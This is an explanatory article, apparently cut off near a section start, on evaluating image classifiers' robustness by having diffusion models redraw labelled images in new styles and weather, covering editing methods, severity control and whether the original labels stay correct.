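# Redrawing labelled images in new styles and weather to test vision models: correct labels, realism and what the tests show

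## Why labelled images are redrawn, and what the test assumes

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. It learns from a training set, a large collection of pictures, each with a label that names what the picture shows. ImageNet, the collection behind much of this research, has 1,000 categories (classes) in its standard version, such as "red fox". To measure how well a classifier has learned, researchers run it on a test set of labelled pictures that they held back from training. The classifier's accuracy is the share of these pictures for which its answer matches the label.

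A classifier may correctly label a photograph from such a test set that shows a red fox in a summer meadow, but that doesn't show whether it would recognise the same fox in a snowstorm or as a cartoon, as people easily do. To find out, researchers can have a generative model, a program that produces pictures, redraw the fox in snow or in cartoon style. A redrawn image is a test image that a generative model makes to show the same labelled content in another style or weather. Some redrawn images start from a real photograph, others from a picture of the class that the generator made itself. Either way, the redrawn image keeps the label of the picture it started from, so nobody has to label it by hand. Reusing the label in this way accounts for much of the method's appeal and many of its problems.

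### Distribution shift and robustness

A classifier usually does best on pictures like the ones it learned from. The training set and the ordinary test set come from the same distribution, and a distribution shift is a difference between the pictures a model learned from and those it is given later. In *OOD-CV*, a benchmark of photographs with unusual weather, textures and backgrounds, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out that a shift can only be defined relative to particular training data. For example, a fox in snow is not a shift if the training photographs include plenty of them. A cartoon fox is new to a classifier trained only on ImageNet, because ImageNet's annotators were told to collect photographs and leave out paintings and drawings (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, *The Many Faces of Robustness*, 2020), but a model trained on a billion Instagram pictures has already seen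 many drawings.

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, draw a finer distinction between rare conditions and a true change of distribution. They describe a picture as the product of a chain of causes: the object of interest, its surroundings (including weather and lighting), the camera, and a final rendering step that may compress or stylise the picture. Snow in Florida is a rare value of the weather variable, but it falls within the same distribution. For a system that reads street signs, a move to another country with different signs and a different script is a true change of distribution. In their account, evaluating robustness means setting one variable to rare values, which causal theorists call an intervention, and seeing how well the model performs. Snow around the fox is then an intervention on the surroundings,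 and the cartoon is an intervention on the rendering step.

In *CNS-Bench*, a benchmark of generated images that builds on this account, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) call both kinds of change nuisance shifts. A nuisance shift is a change in the image, such as in style or weather, that should not change the correct answer. The strength of the shift is its severity, which for snow can range from a few flakes to an animal half buried.

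Robustness is a matter of how well accuracy holds up under such a shift, and the plainest measure is the accuracy drop: accuracy on unshifted images minus accuracy on shifted ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, explain it with two invented models. One falls from 80% to 75%, the other from 90% to 76%. The more accurate model is still slightly ahead on the shifted pictures, but it lost 14 points where its rival lost 5, so the rival counts as more robust. Models that do better on ordinary pictures also tend to do better on shifted ones, and Taori and colleagues correct for this with a quantity they name effective robustness:

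$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are the accuracies of model $f$ on the standard and the shifted test set, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. A model with $\rho = 0$ is only as robust as its standard accuracy would suggest.

### Earlier ways of getting shifted pictures

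The direct way to get a cartoon fox is to search for an existing picture. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They searched mainly on Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid annotators selected the correct results, and graduate students rechecked the labels. Such a set is limited to what people have made and posted, so the team chose its classes partly by how many renditions it could find. Strawberries, for example, were easier to find than radiators. For OOD-CV, Zhao and colleagues looked for pictures that differ from the training data in only one respect, such as weather. They collected 2,632 images across 10 classes, and annotation took more than 650 hours. Collections like these do not show the same fox in both a meadow and snow, so any comparison involves different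 animals as well as different weather.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 computed corruptions, including snow, frost, fog and types of noise and blur, to ImageNet photographs at five severities. Each corrupted picture can be compared with its exact original, but the weather is crude. The fog is a random cloud pattern over the whole frame, no thicker for a distant fox than for a near one, and the snow never settles on the animal's back. Researchers have disagreed about how useful such tests are. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to naturally occurring ones weakly at best, while Hendrycks and colleagues reported that some of the gains do carry over for blur and artistic renditions.

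Style transfer repaints one picture in the style of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used it to build Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph takes on the style of a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434. A fox, for example, loses the texture of its fur but mostly keeps its shape. The technique changes surface appearance, but Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, a test set of generated pictures, object that it gives no control over broader features such as the background.

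Three-dimensional rendering gives the most control. With Leclerc, Salman and colleagues' *3DB* (2021), a user places a 3D model of an object in a scene and sets its pose, background, texture and distance from the camera. But every object needs its own model, and the team collected models for 16 ImageNet classes. Dünkel and colleagues also note that snow is very hard to produce in a traditional rendering pipeline.

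A generator that works from a written description seems to avoid these limits. It can produce an image of a fox in a blizzard without a 3D model of a fox or a real photograph of that scene, and it can put snow on the ground, in the air and on the fur.

### Diffusion models and multimodal models

Most of the generators in this line of work are diffusion models. They displaced older designs such as the generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones; Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, traces that history. A diffusion model learns from pictures that its developers gradually ruin. They add a little random noise to a training picture, then a little more, until nothing of the original remains. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for one such step:

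$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big)$$

The picture at step $t$ is a slightly faded copy of the previous picture plus random noise, and the small number $\beta_t$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ above) sets how much noise is added. A neural network then learns to reverse this process, removing a little noise at each step. After training, it can turn pure noise into a new picture. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the process as running from coarse to fine, with structure and detail growing more coherent as noise is removed.

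At every step, the network also receives an encoded text description, such as "a red fox in snow", which guides the picture towards matching it. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) made this possible with much less computation by running the steps on a compressed representation of the picture instead of on its pixels. Stable Diffusion, which was used to make several of these test sets, works this way.

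Researchers can test multimodal models, which take images and text together, as well as classifiers with a fixed list of answers. CLIP, an early multimodal model that is still widely used, scores how well a picture and a sentence match. Researchers can use it as a classifier by offering it sentences such as "A photo of a red fox" and "A photo of a grey fox" and taking the best match as its answer. Chat models answer questions about a picture in free text, which is harder to mark. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues asked two early chat models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, to identify the main object from two options, the correct category and the wrong category that CLIP had found most likely.

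### The argument behind the test

Whatever the generator and whatever the tested model, the inference from a wrong answer to a weakness runs through the same four premises.

1. The redrawn image still shows the labelled class. This fails if the generator, told to add snow, also gives the fox a white coat and so produces an Arctic fox, which is a different ImageNet class.
2. The redrawn image is realistic in the sense the test needs. This fails if the picture contains something that the model would never meet in use, such as a fox with five legs.
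3. Only the style or weather has changed. This fails if the generator also shrinks the fox, turns its head away or leaves faint traces of its own in the pixels.
4. The model handled the unshifted version. This fails if the classifier had already taken the fox in the meadow for a dog.

If all four hold and the model gets the redrawn image wrong, the error shows a lack of robustness to that style or weather.

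The first premise, label preservation, is easy to overlook because the usual notation hides it. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

which is the chance, averaged over corruptions $c$, that the classifier's answer for the corrupted picture $c(x)$ equals $y$. But $y$ is the label of the clean picture $x$. For a thin computed fog the substitution is harmless; a generator that repaints the whole scene has far more room to break it. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, an early proposal for tests of this sort, start from a plain requirement: the network should answer "fox" whenever the picture belongs to the class fox. No formula settles whether a new picture belongs, and software testers know this difficulty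 as the oracle problem.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) uses handwritten digits to show how altering an image can make its label wrong. One distorted 9 is still a 9, and a classifier that misreads it has made a mistake. Another is still a clear digit, but people no longer read it as a 9, and a third is not a digit at all. A test that counts all three as errors overstates the classifier's weakness, and Maryam and colleagues write that existing test generators often assume the original label still holds. The traditional remedy is to have people check the images. Taori and colleagues restricted their main comparisons to test sets that people had thoroughly reviewed, because only then should an ideal classifier show no substantial gap between ordinary and shifted images. Human checking has limits, though. Geirhos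 and colleagues made a separate set of images by giving one object the texture of another, and a substantial fraction of them seemed hard for human observers as well as for the networks.

What counts as realistic depends on the purpose of the test. A cartoon fox should resemble the cartoons that people draw, but it doesn't need to pass for a photograph. A snowy street used to test a driving system should obey the physics of snow, whether or not it looks attractive.

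In the intervention that Drenkow and colleagues have in mind, the experimenter sets the weather and nothing else changes, including the object. Generated pictures depart furthest from this scheme on the second condition, because in a diffusion model the word "snow" acts on the whole picture. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows an edit that was supposed to turn a cloudy scene sunny but also altered the positions and colours of the cars, which a vehicle detector has to find. Another edit failed to change the weather. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) reports a similar problem with earlier editing methods, which disturb regions unrelated to the requested change.

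Dünkel and colleagues note that even plain Stable Diffusion pictures of ImageNet classes, with no change in weather or style requested, differ enough from ImageNet photographs to lower a classifier's accuracy. Comparing photographs with generated snow scenes would therefore attribute the generator's effect to the snow. It is fairer to compare generated images of foxes in snow with generated images of foxes without snow.

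Researchers satisfy the last premise in two ways. Some check that the model classifies each original picture correctly. The search procedure of Maryam and colleagues stops if the classifier gets the starting image wrong, and Geirhos and colleagues built their texture-swapped images only from pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Others measure the drop in average accuracy, which subtracts the errors the model would have made anyway. Averages are enough for ranking models, but they do not show whether the snow caused a particular classifier to misclassify a particular fox.

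The premises are also hard to satisfy together. A fox redrawn in light snow is still plainly a fox, but few models will misclassify it. Heavier snow makes the test harder, but also makes it more likely that the redrawing has removed the animal or turned it into something else.

Where real pictures of the shifted kind exist, researchers can check directly whether a model's performance changes on them as it does on generated images. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this for medical images in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. Their generator, which is not a diffusion model, altered chest X-rays to look as if another manufacturer's scanner had taken them, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. They then compared the change in the classifiers' performance with the change on real X-rays from that scanner, matched for age and diagnosis.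 Overall, the generated images gave a closer estimate of the real change than adjustments of brightness, contrast or blur did, though in mammograms the estimate was too small. The generator had learned from images taken with the target scanners. Researchers redraw images because most classes and most kinds of weather have no matching set of real pictures.

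## How a generative model changes style or weather

What the generator receives from the original picture largely determines whether a redrawn fox still matches its label and whether only the weather around it changes. Some methods give the generator only the name of the class. Others give it a noisy copy of the picture, an outline of the animal, or the exact pixels of a part that must stay the same. The methods below are ordered roughly from those that preserve the least of the original to those that preserve the most. The order is not exact because the methods preserve different things. An outline, for example, closely fixes a fox's pose but carries no information about the colour of its fur.

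### New pictures from a class prompt

The simplest method generates images from text prompts, without a source picture. A researcher gives the generator the prompt "a picture of a red fox" for the unshifted image and "a picture of a red fox in heavy snow" for the shifted one. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, putting the class names into 80 caption templates, some of them for sketches and other renditions. They made 1.3 million images for training classifiers and 50,000 for testing them, as many as ImageNet has.

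The two fox pictures share only the class name, so everything else can differ, including the animal's pose and size, the camera angle and the background. Starting both pictures from the same random noise does not solve this. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) kept the noise fixed, changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake", and got a cake with a completely different shape. Adding "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape as well as its colour.

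Averaging over many pictures cancels random differences, but not those that consistently come with the word "snow". If foxes in snow mostly stand far from the camera in the generator's training photographs, the foxes in its snow scenes will tend to be small, and a classifier may fail because of their size rather than the snow.

To bring the unshifted pictures closer to ImageNet photographs, Dünkel and colleagues use textual inversion, a technique that leaves the generator alone and learns a new "word" for it. The word is a list of numbers, of the kind that the text encoder produces for ordinary words. Training adds noise $\epsilon$ to ImageNet photographs of the class and adjusts the word until the generator predicts that noise as accurately as possible, which means minimising

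$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\psi(\cdot, f_\psi(c))\|^2$$

where $f_\psi(c)$ is the encoded class description and $\epsilon_\psi$ the generator's prediction. The learned word then stands in for "red fox" in the prompt. Across 100 classes, this lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between two sets of images, from 33.8 to 27.1 when the team compared the generated pictures with ImageNet. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, rose from 68% to 74% on the unshifted pictures. Textual inversion therefore removes part of the generator's own effect, but not all of it.

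### Adding noise and removing it again

A researcher can preserve part of an existing picture by starting the generator partway through its process. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds a measured amount of noise to the picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise erases fine detail before it erases the broad layout, so the model generates new detail over the old layout. If the prompt mentions snow, the new detail will tend to be snowy.

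One number controls the result: the noise level $t_0$, between 0 and 1. At 0 the picture comes back unchanged, and at 1 nothing of it survives. Meng and colleagues developed the method to turn rough strokes of colour into realistic photographs, and levels between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable starting pictures. Higher levels gave more realistic results that resembled the strokes less. They also prove a limit on how far the output can move from the original picture $x$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

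$$\|x - \mathrm{SDEdit}(x; t_0)\|_2^2 \le \sigma^2(t_0)\left(C\sigma^2(t_0) + d + 2\sqrt{-d\log\delta} - 2\log\delta\right)$$

Here $\sigma(t_0)$ is the strength of the added noise, $d$ is the number of values that make up the picture, and $C$ caps the size of the network's output. The limit on pixel distance loosens as the noise grows, but pixel distance is a poor guide to whether the label is still correct. Turning a fox's coat white can make the label wrong while changing few pixels if the fox is small in the picture, whereas snowfall can change the whole meadow without affecting the label.

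A photograph is already realistic, so the practical question for a robustness test is whether there is enough noise for the model to change the style or weather. In *SynCDR*, Mishra and colleagues (2024) generated training data for a system that finds pictures of the same category across styles, such as a photograph and a painting of one bird species. They chose a noise level of 0.3, which gave the best validation results. Some edits were still too weak at that level, such as a sketch that should have become a painting but stayed colourless, while higher levels often changed the category.

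ELITE, a method that encodes the object in a picture as a new word and then asks for "a painting of" that word, gave better training data. Its outputs looked more natural because they did not have to follow the source picture closely. This makes it less suitable for testing than for training, since a classifier can learn from a painted bird in any pose, but a test that compares a bird before and after a change of style requires the pose to stay the same.

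Tumanyan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation*, compared three noise levels and found the same trade-off. Low noise kept the structure but hardly changed the appearance, while high noise changed the appearance but damaged the structure.

### Editing by instruction

*InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) trained a diffusion model to follow commands such as "make it snow". The model receives the whole original picture and the instruction at every denoising step. Training it requires many pairs of pictures showing a scene before and after an edit. Few such pairs exist, so the team generated them. They wrote 700 instructions, each with captions describing the picture before and after the edit, and used these to fine-tune the language model GPT-3, which then wrote over 450,000 more. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated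 100 candidate pairs of images for each pair of captions, and the team used CLIP to select those in which the change between the images matched the change between the captions.

Two settings, called guidance scales, govern the edit. At each step the network predicts the noise three times: without picture or instruction, with the picture alone, and with both. The model then combines the predictions:

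$$\tilde{e} = e(z_t, \varnothing, \varnothing) + s_I\,[e(z_t, c_I, \varnothing) - e(z_t, \varnothing, \varnothing)] + s_T\,[e(z_t, c_I, c_T) - e(z_t, c_I, \varnothing)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image, $c_I$ the original picture, $c_T$ the instruction, and $\varnothing$ a missing input. The brackets after $s_I$ and $s_T$ isolate the effects of the picture and the instruction, respectively. Raising the image scale $s_I$ therefore pulls the output towards the original fox, and raising the text scale $s_T$ pulls it towards the snow. According to *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023), more image guidance preserves detail but weakens the edit, while more text guidance risks overdoing it.

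Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with $s_T$ between 5 and 10 and $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5, and they tuned both for each picture. A benchmark that does the same can't use the settings as a measure of severity, but if it uses the same settings for every image, some images will barely change and others will be spoiled.

To measure the trade-off, the team also fixed the text scale at 7.5, varied the image scale from 1.0 to 2.2, and scored each output on its similarity to the original picture and on how well the change in the image matched the change in the caption. One score rose as the other fell, but InstructPix2Pix stayed notably closer to the original than SDEdit did for the same amount of change. Both scores come from CLIP, so they measure overall resemblance and do not show whether the animal is still a red fox.

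Brooks and colleagues show failures in which the model changes the image too much or misses the specified object. Some side effects are sensible, such as the ripples that appeared in the water when the model added boats to a lake. Others come from associations in the training data. An instruction to make people look like doctors or flight attendants also introduced correlations between profession and gender. Similarly, a model that associates snow with white animals could turn a fox white when adding snow.

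### Reusing attention maps and features

Other methods need no extra training. They record some of the generator's internal calculations while it draws the original picture and reuse them while it draws the edited one. Hertz and colleagues reuse cross-attention maps, which link each word of the prompt to regions of the picture:

$$M = \mathrm{Softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The matrix $Q$ comes from the picture's features and $K$ from the words. Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector that the formula compares. The entry $M_{ij}$ sets how strongly word $j$ affects position $i$. In a picture of a fox, the map for the word "fox" has its highest values where the fox is.

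To add snow, Prompt-to-Prompt runs the prompts "a red fox in a meadow" and "a red fox in a meadow in snow" side by side from the same noise. At each step, it copies the attention maps for the shared words from the first run into the second. The added words keep their own maps, so snow can appear while the fox and the meadow stay roughly in place.

The user also chooses how many steps the copying lasts. Hertz and colleagues varied it from none of the steps to all of them. When they changed a word without any copying, the model produced an unrelated picture. Copying at every step could preserve the old shapes even where they conflicted with the new prompt, and a bicycle that should have become a car remained a bicycle. Because the early steps settle the composition, copying during those steps alone can be enough to preserve it.

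Prompt-to-Prompt also offers an early form of severity control. Multiplying the attention map for "snowy" by a number between −2 and 2 puts less or more snow on a mountain, an amount that is hard to specify in words. The survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) counts this kind of control over attention maps among the most effective recent techniques for generating detailed images.

This editing works most cleanly on pictures the generator made, because their starting noise is known. For a photograph, a researcher must first find starting noise that the generator would turn into that image, a step called inversion. Hertz and colleagues did this by running the generator's steps in reverse. The results were often satisfactory, but some photographs came out visibly distorted. Weakening the influence of the prompt improved the reconstruction but left less scope for editing. Where the distortion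 was bad, they used the attention maps to find the regions that should not change and restored these from the original.

Researchers can also use inversion to make a reconstruction control, for example by inverting a photograph of a fox and regenerating it with no change requested. The resulting picture contains the generator's artifacts but no new weather, so any accuracy that a classifier loses on such pictures is due to the generator.

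Cross-attention maps locate whole objects better than they locate parts. Tumanyan and colleagues found that Prompt-to-Prompt kept the layout only roughly, and in one example it changed the number of ducks. Their own method, Plug-and-Play, instead copies the features of an intermediate layer and the self-attention from the original run. The features mark out parts such as the head, torso and legs, and the self-attention records how strongly each position in the picture relates to every other position.

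Plug-and-Play takes self-attention from several layers but features from only one intermediate layer, to keep the original image's appearance from leaking into the edit. Copying features from deeper layers as well preserved the structure better but let colours through, such as the red of a T-shirt. In a cartoon edit, this kind of leakage could leave photographic fur on the fox.

The team tested Plug-and-Play on one set of 148 image and prompt pairs and another of 150 drawn from ImageNet-R. It kept structure about as well as SDEdit at very low noise and matched the requested text about as well as SDEdit at very high noise, which improves the trade-off between the two. But many of the prompts asked for a change of category, for instance from a horse to a robot horse, and the method succeeded by fitting the new object into the old outline. Preserving structure therefore doesn't guarantee that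 the label stays correct, since an edit could turn a red fox into an Arctic fox while keeping its outline.

### Outlines and protected regions

ControlNet makes the outline an explicit input. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, let the user supply a map along with the prompt. It can be an edge drawing, a depth map, or a segmentation map, which assigns every pixel to a category such as "animal" or "road". They freeze Stable Diffusion, make a trainable copy of the part that encodes the picture, and feed the map into the copy. For one block of the network, the combined output is

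$$y_c = \mathcal{F}(x; \Theta) + \mathcal{Z}\big(\mathcal{F}(x + \mathcal{Z}(c; \Theta_{z1}); \Theta_c); \Theta_{z2}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}(x;\Theta)$ is the frozen block acting on features $x$, $\Theta_c$ are the weights of the copy, and $c$ is the encoded map. The weights of the connecting layers $\mathcal{Z}$ start at zero, so the added term is also zero when training begins. Stable Diffusion then works as before, so the new parts cannot damage it with random noise. During training the team also blanked half of the prompts, which pushes the network to recognise what the map shows.

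The generator can change anything the map leaves out. An edge drawing preserves the fox's ears and legs but not its orange coat. Edges from a whole photograph can preserve too much, including details that should change, such as blades of grass that heavy snow would cover. The generator also follows the map only approximately. In *ControlNet++*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) extracted a new map from each generated picture and compared it with the input map. They found significant deviations, then trained ControlNet directly to reduce them. This improved a standard measure of region overlap by 11.1% for segmentation maps and a similarity score by 13.4% for line drawings. Comparing the maps matters most when the label is itself a map of the scene, as in segmentation.

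Inpainting protects the original pixels most firmly. The researcher marks a region, and the generator repaints only what lies outside it. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses inpainting to keep the road and repaint the scenery around it.

The protected fox cannot turn into another species, but it also gets no snow on its back and keeps the light of a July afternoon in the middle of a blizzard. A classifier that fails on such a picture may be reacting to this mismatch. The problem is worse for style changes, because the fox stays photographic when the background becomes a cartoon. Hertz and colleagues add that masking discards the structure of the repainted area, so the trees behind the fox may be different trees. Baresi and colleagues tried to blend the two parts with a second pass, which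 adds some noise to the whole picture and removes it using an edge map as a guide. This makes the picture more coherent, but the protected region can change again.

### The sliders in CNS-Bench

Most of these methods have a strength setting, but none was designed to produce a graded series, from a light dusting of snow to a blizzard, across many classes. In CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues build such a series with sliders. They first tried moving the encoded prompt gradually from "red fox" towards "red fox in snow". This worked for some classes, but for others the pictures became unrealistic or the shift did not grow steadily.

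A slider is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a compact correction to the weights of a trained network. The original weights $\theta$ stay as they are, and training produces a small set of additional numbers, $\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}$. "Low-rank" means that each correction is the product of two much smaller tables of numbers, which makes it cheap to learn and store. At generation time, the scale $s$ sets how much of the correction to apply:

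$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}$$

At $s = 0$ the generator is unchanged. Larger values push it further in the learned direction.

To learn that direction, the team gives the generator two descriptions: $c$, the plain class ("red fox"), and $c_+$, the class under the nuisance shift ("red fox in heavy snow"). The modified generator receives only the plain description, but should favour pictures that fit both:

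$$p_{\theta^*}(X \mid c) \leftarrow p_\theta(X \mid c) \cdot p_\theta(X \mid c_+)^{\eta}$$

The fixed number $\eta$ weights the snowy description. Diffusion models work with predictions of noise instead of probabilities, and the product of probabilities corresponds to a sum of predictions. Training therefore minimises the mean squared error between two terms:

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(X, c, t);\ \epsilon_\theta(X, c, t) + \epsilon_\theta(X, c_+, t)\big)$$

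The left side is the modified network's prediction for the plain description at step $t$. The right side is the sum of the original network's predictions for the plain and snowy descriptions, with the weight $\eta$ left out. After training, the prompt no longer has to mention snow, because the adapter adds it.

The team trained a separate adapter for every combination of class and shift, since snow on a fox looks different from snow on a school bus. With 100 classes and 14 shifts, this meant training 1,400 adapters, which took about 2,000 hours on graphics processors. Eight shifts are styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. The other six are heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. Adding adapters together can combine shifts, for example to draw a cartoon fox in the snow.

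To preserve the layout, Dünkel and colleagues run Stable Diffusion 2.0 for 100 steps and switch the adapter on only for the last 75. In the first 25 steps, the generator draws an ordinary fox and fixes its position and pose. The adapter then changes the surfaces and surroundings. If it were active from the start, it would also rearrange the scene.

The series starts from generated images rather than photographs, which avoids the distortions caused by inverting a photograph into noise. For each class and shift, the team takes 50 different noise patterns and draws six versions from each, at scales 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The version at scale 0 is the baseline for the other five. The test measures how much accuracy a classifier loses between generated images, so applying the result to photographs is an inference.

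The scale also measures severity only approximately. Raising it by 0.5 increased CLIP's score for the shift in only 73% of cases. A slider learns whatever the generator associates with foxes in snow, including unwanted associations. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that these remain and that a failure cannot always be attributed to the intended shift alone.

### One fox at several strengths

Suppose a researcher starts with a photograph of a red fox in a summer meadow and applies SDEdit with the prompt "a red fox in heavy snow". At a noise level of 0.2, the fox's orange coat, black legs and white-tipped tail would probably survive, and so would most of the green grass. The label would still be correct, but there would be hardly any snow to test the model on. Around 0.5, the generator can replace the grass with snow. The fox should still be in the same place, but its coat and face are partly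 new and depend on the prompt and the foxes in the generator's training data. At 0.9, only a vague arrangement of light and dark remains from the photograph. The snow may look convincing, but the fox may have turned round, shrunk or become an Arctic fox. A reconstruction control, which repeats the process at each noise level with a prompt describing the original meadow, would show how much of the damage comes from the noise and how much from the request for snow.

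The CNS-Bench slider preserves more of its fox image. The generator first draws a fox in ordinary surroundings, and the later versions keep its position and pose while snow builds up around it and on it. But as the scale rises, the same conflict appears between making the shift visible and keeping the class recognisable. When Dünkel and colleagues asked people whether they could clearly see the intended shift in images from the finished benchmark, they said yes for 24% of images at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. Over the same range, in a separate set of snow and cartoon images, the number accepted as still showing their class fell from 2,906 to 2,110 out of 2,966.

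A benchmark that stays at scale 1 therefore consists largely of images whose shift people cannot clearly identify, so passing it is only weak evidence that a classifier can handle the shift. Scale 2.5 provides a serious test, but more of the images need checking. Reporting results separately for several scales at least lets readers see where accuracy starts to fall and where the labels become doubtful.

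### The generators behind the benchmarks

Much of the published work relies on Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.0, both released in 2022. Bansal and Grover used version 1.5, and CNS-Bench uses 2.0. InstructPix2Pix was trained on images generated by version 1.5, and Brooks and colleagues say the quality of those images limits their editor. These generators are old by 2026 standards, so the failure rates researchers measured with them should not be read as failure rates for current ones.

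More recent pipelines often combine the older mechanisms. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) combines the feature copying of Plug-and-Play with ControlNet and a mask that confines the edit. Each part makes up for a weakness in the others. The copied features keep the layout, ControlNet's map keeps the boundaries, and the mask stops a colour change from spreading into the background.

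Better generators and tighter controls can prevent accidental changes, such as a fox turning white because the prompt mentioned snow. They cannot entirely remove the trade-off between making a stronger change and keeping the subject recognizable, because real weather also hides things. In a heavy enough snowstorm, a person may not be able to identify a red fox in a real photograph.

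## When the old label is still correct

A redrawn image preserves its label if the original label is still correct for the new picture. Researchers who test software also use a looser standard, validity, which requires only that people can recognise the picture as belonging to the task's domain, whatever its class. A clear picture of an Arctic fox is valid for an animal classifier even if it is labelled "red fox".

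Of the three misread digits that Maryam and colleagues show, the 9 is valid with its label intact, the other clear digit is valid but has lost its label, and the scrawl is invalid. A little notation makes the difference exact. Let $y$ be the old label, $x'$ the redrawn picture, $f(x')$ the classifier's answer, and $A(x')$ the set of class names that correctly describe the picture. Then

$$\text{the label is preserved if } y \in A(x'), \qquad \text{the classifier is wrong if } f(x') \notin A(x')$$

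A test, though, records an error whenever the classifier's output $f(x')$ differs from the original label $y$. If a 9 has been redrawn as a clear 4 and the classifier outputs "4", the test marks a correct answer as wrong. If the redrawn image is a scrawl, no label is correct and $A(x')$ is empty.

In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) look for pictures that keep their true label but that the classifier labels differently. They write the condition as $\mathrm{oracle}(X') \neq \phi_P(X')$, where the oracle gives the correct label of picture $X'$ and $\phi_P(X')$ is the classifier's answer. This condition can hold even when the true label has changed. For example, if a 9 has become a 4 and the classifier reads it as a 7, the classifier has made a real mistake, but that mistake is no evidence of how well it recognises distorted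 9s.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define an input as valid if a human expert in the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain. Ordinary software can reject invalid inputs, as when a square-root function raises an error for a negative number, but an animal classifier given a picture of a car returns the name of an animal. Riccio and Tonella also distinguish validity from realism, since a digitally altered dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

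An altered picture can remain valid but no longer match its original label. In one experiment, researchers ran five tools that alter pictures until a classifier gives an unexpected answer, then asked people what the resulting pictures showed. One tool, Sinvad, changes the compressed code that a generative model turns into a picture. When Sinvad started from photographs of the house number 5, people judged 90% of its pictures to be valid house numbers, but only 9% of those valid pictures still showed a 5. Across the five tools, an average of 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. For ImageNet pictures of pizza, the lowest figure for any tool was 83%, though each tool supplied only 20 pictures.

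These percentages understate how often an alteration leaves the label correct, because the tools kept only the pictures on which the classifier seemed to fail. If a 5 is altered into a 1, the picture is easily kept, since the answer "1" counts as a failure. The gap between 90% and 9% is still a reason for caution about validity scores. ImageNet covers so many kinds of object that almost any clear picture of a thing counts as valid, including a picture of an Arctic fox that should have shown a red fox.

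### One edit, several labels

Whether a label stays correct also depends on the kind of label. Take a photograph of a red fox on the grass beside a country road. For a classifier, the label is a class name, such as "red fox". For a segmentation model, it is a map that assigns each pixel to "animal", "road" or "grass". For a driving system, it is the steering angle a driver would choose.

| Edit | Class name | Pixel map | Steering angle |
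|---|---|---|---|
| The fox's coat turns white | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| The fox moves along the verge | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| The road bends the other way | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Snow hides the edge of the road | Correct | Depends on whether snow-covered road counts as road | Correct if a driver would still steer the same way |

Whether an edit keeps the old label correct depends on the task. A generator that has passed a check on class names may still be useless for testing segmentation. For a model that answers questions about the picture, even the colour of a coat can be the correct answer, so changing it can make the old label wrong.

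### Hard cases among class names

A class name stays correct through larger changes to an image than a pixel map does. But many classes have vague boundaries, and changing the style or weather can make it less clear whether an image still belongs to its class.

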